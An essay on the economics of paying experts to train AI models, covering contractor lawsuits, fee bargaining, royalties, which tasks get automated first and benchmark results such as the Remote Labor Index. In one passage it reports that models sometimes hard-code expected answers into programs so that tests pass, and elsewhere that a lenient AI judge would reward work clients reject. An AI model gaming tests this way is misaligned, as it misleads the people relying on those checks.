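Surge AI has faced a similar suit in California since 20 May 2025. The workers say they did not receive the minimum wage, overtime and breaks that employees get, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm, which represents them, says Surge also required unpaid training. No outcome has been reported. Gazetteer SF reports that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale on 9 May 2025, the same day that a former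 employee, Chloe Agape, filed another wage claim against the company.

Workers have also filed at least seven lawsuits over the theft of data from Mercor in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. In one, they allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, monitoring meant to protect customers from dishonest contractors also put the contractors' own data at risk of theft.

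Employee status would help some experts much more than others. A lawyer earning $400 an hour for a few evenings a month would gain little from a minimum wage and may prefer the freedom to stop. But some contributors to Mercor's simulated workplaces spent 16 hours a day on them for several days. At $85 an hour, a contractor earns $1,360 for a 16-hour day. A Californian employee entitled to overtime would earn $1,870, because the rate rises to one and a half times the base rate after eight hours and to twice the base rate after twelve.

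### Why the fee ignores the value of the lesson

Even with better conditions, experts would not share in the value of what they teach. In the worked example from the break-even section, 200 experts earn a total of $1.0 million for teaching a model a skill that saves $48.5 million a year before teaching costs. Their pay equals about 2% of the first year's saving, and they receive nothing from the savings in later years.

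To see why they accept this, suppose that 1,000 people can teach a skill, and that automating it will cost them $100,000 each in lost income, or $100 million in total. The developer needs 100 of them for 50 hours each. An expert who refuses to teach the model will still lose $100,000, because the developer will hire somebody else, so the fee only has to make up for the 50 hours. If experts value their time at $100 an hour, a fee of $5,000 is enough. The developer then pays $500,000 in total, while the profession loses 200 times as much.

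The lowest fee an expert will accept is therefore:

value of the expert's time + *q* × the expert's loss from automation

where *q* is the chance that the expert's refusal would stop the model from learning the skill. With *q* at zero the fee is $5,000, and with *q* at 1% it is $6,000.

Actual rates fit this account reasonably well. Programming is one of the most common uses of AI, yet the advertised rate for software engineers is lower than the rate for condensed matter physicists, who are much harder to find. Experts will also teach a model for less when other work is scarce, even if the lesson is worth just as much to the developer. Handshake found in August 2025 that job adverts on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen by 26%, according to 凤凰网.

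### When experts can ask for more

Experts have more bargaining power when a developer can't do without them. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 know the hardest part of the work. Each of them can stop the project, so *q* is 1 and each can ask for $105,000. The developer's bill rises from $500,000 to $10.5 million. But the other 900 still lose $100,000 each and receive nothing, so the scarcity helps only those 100 experts.

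Experts can also gain by organising, but nearly all of them have to take part. If 900 of the 1,000 agree to refuse, the remaining 100 are enough to teach the model, so the project fails only if at least 901 refuse. If all 1,000 bargained together, they would want at least $100.5 million, including payment for their time. A developer expecting to earn $300 million from the skill could pay that, but one expecting $60 million would abandon the project.

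Experts who are hard to replace today may soon be easier to replace. A developer that finds a group of experts too expensive can lower *q* by using company records instead, having a model write more of the rubrics, or copying the skill from a competitor's model.

The profession may also lose less than expected, or nothing, if people buy much more of its work once it is cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the price of a contract review from $1,000 to $400, of which $300 pays a lawyer to check the result. Lawyers earn as much as before if the number of reviews rises to 3.3 times its old level. That could happen if many small businesses currently sign contracts without review. Such growth is unlikely for work that customers need only once, such as a will.

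### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

*Too Much Data*, a 2022 paper by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, analyses a similar problem in the market for personal data. When people share data with an online platform, they also reveal information about others who resemble them. Those people then have less privacy to protect, so they will accept a lower price for their own data.

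In a simple case, two people each value their privacy at $100, and *ρ* is the correlation between their data. Once the first has sold, the platform can already work out a share *ρ*² of what it wants to know about the second. The second will therefore accept:

$100 × (1 − *ρ*²)

With a correlation of 0.9, each person will accept $19 if they expect the other to sell, so the platform can get $200 worth of privacy for $38. It will buy even if the data is worth only $60 to it, which leaves the two people and the platform $140 worse off in total. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve this problem and can make it worse.

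The paper is about people selling their privacy, so it applies only by analogy to experts, who sell knowledge. The analogy is close, though, because two merger lawyers who trained at similar firms know many of the same things. Once one has taught a model how to check a contract, the other can't keep that knowledge scarce by refusing to share it.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary remove whatever people's data reveals about those who chose not to share, before the platform sees it. This remedy applies less well to expert-labelled data, because a lawyer's example would teach a model very little without the knowledge that other lawyers also have.

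### What the best customer service agents received

A model can also learn from experts without anyone hiring them to teach it. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company whose customer service agents began using an AI assistant at different times. The assistant had learned from the company's past customer conversations, especially those of its best agents. During chats with customers, it suggested replies that agents could use or ignore.

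The researchers had data on 5,172 agents. They compared changes in the work of agents who had the assistant with changes in the work of those who had not yet received it, which helps to separate its effect from other changes at the company. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled and experienced became only slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. New agents also began to write more like the best ones. With two months' experience and the assistant, they did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

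The top agents received no separate payment for the conversations the assistant learned from. They may also have lost some of their advantage. If a novice resolves two problems an hour and a top agent three, a 30% gain takes the novice to 2.6 and reduces the top agent's lead from 50% to 15%. In many call centres, bonuses depend on outperforming colleagues, so the best agents could earn less because the system had learned from them. The study did not measure the assistant's effect on wages across the company.

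New agents gained a great deal, though, and customers got quicker answers. Letting the top agents veto the assistant would have protected their lead but denied new agents and customers these gains.

### Royalties, unions and pay for data

A royalty would give experts a continuing share of the revenue from what they teach the model. In the worked example, a developer charging $12 a task takes in $6 million a year from 500,000 tasks. A 2% royalty would total $120,000 a year, or $600 for each of the 200 experts, on top of their original $5,000. If competition cut the price to $4, each expert would get $200 a year. A 20% royalty would pay each expert $6,000 a year at the $12 price, but it would reduce the developer's earnings per task from $10 to $7.60 and raise the number of tasks it needs to recover its costs from 304,000 to 400,000.

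Such a royalty would be difficult to calculate because, while a song has known writers, a model's ability to check a contract may come partly from a lawyer's examples, partly from an accountant's and partly from general text. A competitor that copied the skill through distillation would pay the experts nothing. Experts might also have to accept a lower upfront fee, and Katya would lose out if the client dropped the project. Most importantly, royalties would go only to the people who taught the model, although the rest of the profession loses income too.

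Unions could bargain for the whole profession, but experts who are contractors may break American competition law if they agree on prices. The lawsuits over employee status therefore matter for bargaining as well as overtime. Unions also find it hard to control what members do elsewhere. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement limits studios' use of AI but doesn't cover data suppliers. One screenwriter in *You Could Be Next*, a single parent who needed the money, found Mercor through a link that a fellow writer had posted in a Facebook group for the guild. When people need money as she did, even a strongly unionised profession can easily supply the hundred teachers a developer needs.

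A broader proposal is to treat data as labour. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that people deserve pay for the data that companies treat as a free by-product, and suggested unions to bargain over it. This would help the customer service agents more than Mercor's lawyers, who are already paid to make data. For example, an employer could pay agents a bonus when their conversations are used for training. The bonus would probably be small, because one agent's conversations are usually easy to replace with another's.

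Mercor's contractors often don't know which company they are working for or what it will do with their answers, and their contracts forbid them to discuss the details. Defenders of the present system can point out that experts choose the work, often at a higher hourly rate than they could get elsewhere, but that choice is less informed than it looks. A lawyer might accept $150 an hour to improve a general chatbot but refuse to help build a product aimed at the lawyer's own clients.

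The gain to users is the best argument for the present system. At $12 a task, customers in the worked example save $43.5 million in the first year. The developer makes about $2.0 million after paying for the teaching, and the supplier keeps $540,000 before its own expenses. People who couldn't afford the work at $120 can now buy it.

Much of that saving comes from other people's wages. Workers previously earned $60 million a year from these tasks and now earn $10.5 million for checking and redoing them. Their overall loss depends on what they do with the 825,000 hours this frees. If they find equally well-paid work, they lose only the trouble of switching to it. If the new work pays 20% less, they lose $9.9 million a year, and if they find none, $49.5 million. In the first two cases customers gain enough to compensate the workers in full, but no one is currently required to do so.

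Treating the experts better would cost developers very little. If the 200 experts in the example were paid 20% more, to cover waiting time and cancelled projects, the teaching cost would rise by about $308,000, including the supplier's usual percentage. The break-even volume would rise from 31,300 to 34,500 tasks, and at 500,000 tasks a year the skill would pay for itself in 25 days instead of 23. Compensating everyone who loses work is a much larger undertaking, and taxes would be a more sensible way to fund it than experts' contracts, since most of those people will never have taught a model.

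## Which tasks are automated first

An AI developer can't teach every task at once, so it has good reason to start with the ones that repay the cost of teaching soonest. Under the break-even formula, a task is a better candidate if people do it often, for high pay, and in much the same way at every employer. It also helps if the task is cheap to score, because the developer must score the model's attempts during training and somebody must check its work afterwards. Tasks where a missed mistake does little harm are better candidates too.

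These qualities don't always go together. Three hypothetical tasks each take a person two hours: fixing a software bug, building a small financial model in a spreadsheet, and advising a homeowner on one county's zoning rules. The programmer earns $60 an hour, the banker $120 and the zoning adviser $90. The AI model costs $2 per task to run. Its work is acceptable 80% of the time, and a person redoes the rest.

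The bug fix is much cheaper to check than the spreadsheet or the advice. Automatic tests of the repaired program cost $1, and a programmer's five-minute review of the change costs another $5. A second banker needs an hour to go through the spreadsheet's formulas, and a second adviser needs an hour to compare the advice with the county's rules.

| Task | Human cost | Checking cost | Saving per task | Teaching cost | Break-even volume | Tasks a year | Time to break even |
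|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | $120 | $6 | $88 | $2 million | 22,700 | 10 million | 20 hours |
| Financial spreadsheet | $240 | $120 | $70 | $4 million | 57,100 | 2 million | 10 days |
| Zoning advice | $180 | $90 | $52 | $1 million | 19,200 | 2,000 | 9.6 years |

The banker earns twice as much as the programmer, but automating the bug fix saves more per task. A higher wage raises the cost of both doing the work and checking it, since the checker is also a banker. With these figures, automating the spreadsheet would save more than automating the bug fix only if bankers earned over $150 an hour. But if there were no automatic tests and a programmer had to spend an hour checking each fix, the saving on a bug would fall to $34, less than the saving on the spreadsheet.

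Zoning advice has the lowest break-even volume of the three but comes last because one county produces so few questions. It could move up if other counties shared the cost. Suppose the developer taught the model a general method once and the model looked up each county's rules. Three thousand similar counties would produce 6 million questions a year, and the saving would be $312 million, more than twice the $140 million from the spreadsheets.

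Mistakes could wipe out that saving. If one answer in 100 contains an error that a human adviser would not have made, and each error forces a homeowner to tear down a $20,000 extension, errors cost an average of $200 per question. Developers can often undo a bad software fix easily by restoring the previous version. If each bad fix costs $500, the same error rate adds only $5 per bug.

### Why ease of checking matters in training

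In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier it is to check a task's results, the easier it is to train a model to do the task. Many tasks take much longer to do than to check. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can invent a diet, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

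Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good result is, each check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The score also closely reflects the quality of the work, and it can rank several answers rather than just pass or fail them. Bug fixing has most of these properties. A computer can check the final figures in a financial spreadsheet as quickly as it can check a bug fix, but bankers disagree about other aspects of the spreadsheet's quality. Zoning advice may go untested until a county official rules on the building plans weeks later.

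Scoring is a large expense in reinforcement learning because the model makes many attempts. If a model tries each of 1,000 practice tasks 16 times, the developer needs 16,000 scores. These would cost $160 with an automatic test at one cent per score, $1,600 with an AI grader at ten cents, and $1.92 million with a banker paid $120 to spend an hour on each attempt.

Developers can also pay to make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a set of tests for a program. A rubric does the same for a financial spreadsheet. If rubrics cost $500 each, 1,000 of them plus the AI grader cost about $502,000, roughly a quarter of what it would cost to have bankers mark everything. Well-paid work that is hard to check can therefore still be automated early if the developer buys good rubrics. Wei's rule is more useful for estimating the cost of teaching a task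 than for setting a limit on what a model can learn.

He points out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also says, benchmarks without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers would therefore see AI solving mostly easy-to-check tests even if it were just as good at other work. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for particular tests.

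How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how soon AI will learn it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes this as the work of about 1,000 agents. The agents started from a human proof, but few people can follow that proof. Yet Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, half of which took a person less than 12 hours.

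In Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said AI had progressed rapidly in software partly because the work is easy to check. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, whereas judging an essay takes taste. He thought AI would probably do Nobel Prize-winning work before writing a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel, because more of the steps in scientific work can be checked. Software tests are imperfect, though, since models sometimes write the expected answers directly into the code.

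### A map of what AI companies test

If developers concentrate on common, well-paid work that is easy to score, the tests they use should reflect this. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. An AI model matched each benchmark question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor compared some of these matches with those of human experts. A task counts as covered if at least five questions match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

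By this measure, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) but only 924 tasks (5%). The table shows some of the 22 job families.

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Community service | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
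| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Even in the 208 covered occupations, most of the work is untested. They average 4.4 covered tasks each, while a typical occupation on the list has about 20.

Mercor also found that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill, as the break-even formula predicts. They cover lawyers' tasks well but cover few of the tasks done by legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could help with those jobs about as much. The figure for healthcare is low for reasons other than pay, probably that much of the work is physical, mistakes can be dangerous, and results may take months to appear.

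Community service is more surprising, because the work is neither especially well paid nor easy to score. One benchmark question can match several tasks, so a test of report writing might count towards social work even if its designers weren't thinking of social workers.

Mercor sells benchmarks and training data, so it gains if AI companies see large gaps in what they test. It estimates that 90% of American working hours are spent on tasks that tests cover little or not at all, and says it hopes to help fill the gaps. It also left out tests on which the leading models already do very well, so AI may be able to do some of the "uncovered" tasks easily. Mercor also limited the number of tests from each job family because there were so many for software, so software's real lead is probably larger than the table shows.

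In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI reached a similar conclusion about software. They note that earlier tests of AI agents mostly involve programming or online research and writing, while real freelance work is much more varied. Scale competes with Mercor, so this isn't a fully independent check, but the two companies used different lists of jobs.

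Kan and colleagues deliberately chose an uneven mix of tasks for GDPx, SemiAnalysis's benchmark, because they think a test of the strongest models should concentrate on work where those models are most valuable. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including software, finance, law and chip design. They leave out government and real estate, both of which include zoning advice.

### Did the most heavily taught fields improve fastest?

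Benchmarks measure models' skills but aren't necessarily used to train them. A proper test of whether expert data determines the order in which tasks are automated would compare how much developers spent on data in each field with how much their models improved. Developers don't publish their spending by field, so the available scores are only suggestive evidence.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on banking, law and consulting tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5%. It came first in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which uses companies' private code, but scored only 38.8%. In a test of Epoch AI's own office work, it met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch AI would not have accepted any of its output from an employee.

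The high score is in the fields that Mercor teaches most, as one would expect if expert data explained the difference in scores. But the tests differ in difficulty and scoring, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Mercor also sells training tasks that resemble its own test, so a model trained on them might do better on that test than at a real bank.

AI may have progressed early in software for reasons other than expert teaching and automatic tests. Programmers have put a lot of code online, and models may be good at programming partly because they were trained on so much of it. AI companies also employ many programmers, who notice a model's mistakes when they use it for their own work and know how to fix them.

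Real-SWE offers some evidence on the effect of public code, because nobody has published the code or solutions it uses. Its tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems while following a company's own conventions. Fable 5.1's low score suggests that models do worse on unfamiliar code, but the tasks may simply be difficult. A fairer test would compare scores on public and private tasks that take programmers equally long. Specific Labs licenses code from companies to build its tests, so it has an interest in showing that public code isn't enough.

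Teaching models a field heavily doesn't guarantee that they will do better in that field than in others, either. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx but found it bad at software engineering. Models can also improve in a field without much training in it, as when Applied Compute's model got better at medicine after training on other professional work. The evidence is consistent with expert data helping models improve in a field, but it can't show how much of the order of automation is due to that data.

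### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index covers work that is much harder to score automatically. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 finished freelance projects, each with the client's instructions, the necessary files and a professional's result. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, though half cost $200 or less.

The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional, so they instead asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. Three evaluators judged each result, taking about 11 minutes each, and the majority decided.

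| When results appeared | Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's comparison, as reported by Hinchcliffe. He warns against reading 41.3% of these projects as 41.3% of jobs. The share of pay can also be smaller than the share of projects. In October 2025, Manus completed six projects worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the collection's value.

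The overall scores don't show which kinds of project improved most. In October 2025 the few successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites. Agents made sound effects for a video game, separated a singer's voice from the music, designed logos and wrote code for interactive charts. They did badly in architecture and game development, and often submitted incomplete work, such as an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes.

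By mid-2026, models had improved at several kinds of visual work, judging from three examples published by the Center for AI Safety. Fable 5 produced a better engagement ring design, a smoother animated advert and a more accurate floor plan than earlier models, though none of the three was good enough for a client. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made this with an image generator, and its 3D design was crude.

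The early successes don't fit Wei's rule well, because a computer can't easily judge whether a logo is good. Models had already learned from huge numbers of pictures and recordings, and plentiful examples may make up for the lack of an easily computed score. The failures fit the rule better, since Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of them to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially when doing so required looking around a building or playing a game.

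The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge to mark the projects more cheaply. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. A developer who trained a model with this judge would reward a lot of work that clients would refuse. If a person instead spent 11 minutes marking each of 16,000 training attempts, the marking would take about 3,000 hours.

The length of a project was a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, since success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

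Part of the improvement since October 2025 came from giving agents more resources. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project. If Fable 5 used the full $150 each time, it spent about $950 on attempts for every successful project, more than professionals charged on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would come to $363 per success, not counting the cost of checking the results.

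Teaching a model this kind of freelance work may be cheaper than teaching it banking. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of only $41 for each past project, because the work was already done and the freelancers were free to share it. Bankers usually can't sell their old spreadsheets. At $41 each, 100,000 projects would cost $4.1 million, though freelancers might ask for more if they knew that a developer wanted to train a model on their work.

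### Would more data be enough for office work?

In the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview in May 2025, Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken argued that AI could automate most office work even if research stalled, because existing methods would suffice with enough data. Anthropic sells such automation, and Scale was one of the episode's sponsors.

Teaching all 18,797 tasks on the Department of Labor's list would cost roughly $57 billion, at the $3.04 million per task from the earlier worked example. That is about eight times the $7 billion a year that willdepue estimates for spending across the whole expert-data industry. Each year, replacing half the teaching would cost another $29 billion. Both sums are small compared with the wages people earn for the work, which makes teaching a task once attractive. Teaching only the office tasks would cost less, because many of the tasks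 on the list are physical.

However, one "task" on the list can be very broad. One entry for lawyers covers advising clients on business deals, legal liability and whether to go to court. If the average entry contains 100 skills that a developer must teach separately, the cost rises to $5.7 trillion. The Douglas and Bricken claim therefore depends heavily on how much teaching a model one skill improves its work on related ones.

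Patel objects in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that some jobs regularly bring problems nobody can train a model for in advance. He contrasts these jobs with those of bank tellers and travel agents, whose work was predictable enough to automate before modern AI.

Even rare problems of this kind can affect a large share of cases. If a case has ten steps, and each has a 3% chance of requiring something the model was never taught, 26% of cases will need a person's help. More data might lower the chance to 1% per step, but 10% of cases would still need a person. Each further reduction also costs more, because the remaining problems are rarer, so each new example is useful less often.

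Patel also points out that robots still can't do complex, open-ended work, even though developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. A lot of data is therefore not always enough, though office work may be easier because it doesn't involve handling objects.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index would have surprised many people who doubted Douglas and Bricken in 2025. It doesn't prove Douglas and Bricken right, because research continued during that time and new methods may have produced much of the gain. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, where unexpected problems are probably most common. Existing methods may well be enough to automate a large share of office tasks, but "most office work" includes many tasks that nobody has tested.

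### Why AI research may come before more common work

Patel describes a plan in which AI companies automate their own research first and use it to improve models' sample efficiency. That would make it practical to teach the unusual jobs that he thinks are out of reach today. The number of tasks alone would put AI research low on the list, because far fewer people do it than bookkeeping. GDPx includes this kind of self-improvement among its 11 fields.

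Research is valuable because it can lower the cost of all later teaching. Suppose a developer still has 1,000 skills to teach at $3.04 million each. A method that halved this cost would save $1.52 billion. Even a 10% chance of finding one would be worth $152 million, or 50 times the cost of teaching a single skill.

AI companies also have advantages in teaching models to do research. They already employ experts and can use their own records without asking a bank or law firm for access. Much of the work is programming, which is easy to test.

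Choosing which experiments to run is much harder to score. If testing an idea takes $10,000 of computing, scoring 16,000 attempts would cost $160 million, a million times as much as scoring the same number of bug fixes. Smaller experiments would cost less, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Developers are therefore likely to automate the programming in AI research well before they can automate the judgement about which experiments to run.

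### Tasks and jobs

Automating a task doesn't necessarily eliminate anyone's job. Patel's list of automated work includes bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of what tellers did, but banks still employ tellers for other tasks.

As with the contract reviews in the previous section, growing demand can make up for the lost work. If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours needed for each project, people will have as much work as before only if the number of projects grows to:

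1 / (1 − *s*) times its old level

If AI automates 40% of the hours, customers must buy about 1.7 times as much to keep the total hours of human work the same, and if it automates 90%, they must buy ten times as much.

Demand for software could grow a lot, because many firms want programs that they can't afford to have written. Foody expects it to grow, and Patel bets on demand for human software engineers mainly because AI makes them more useful. Demand for tax preparation has less room to grow, since households won't file more returns if each one gets cheaper. Bug fixing could therefore be among the first tasks that AI takes over while programmers remain in demand, and tax preparers could lose work even if AI takes over their tasks later.

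Freelance markets offer some early evidence. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a UCLA study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to AI. Clients also seemed to care less about skill, since freelancers' education, experience and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rate became more useful.

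A 7% fall is modest, but the data ends before Fable 5 appeared. At that time, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 5%. The change in what clients look for may matter more to experienced freelancers, who could keep finding work but lose the higher pay their skill used to earn.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reported the more encouraging finding that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelance hiring, so both benefit from good news about AI and freelancing. Larger budgets also don't show that freelancers as a whole are earning more, because clients may have moved the money from other work. A translator who loses clients to AI would have to learn how to build a chatbot before benefiting from a well-paid project to build one.
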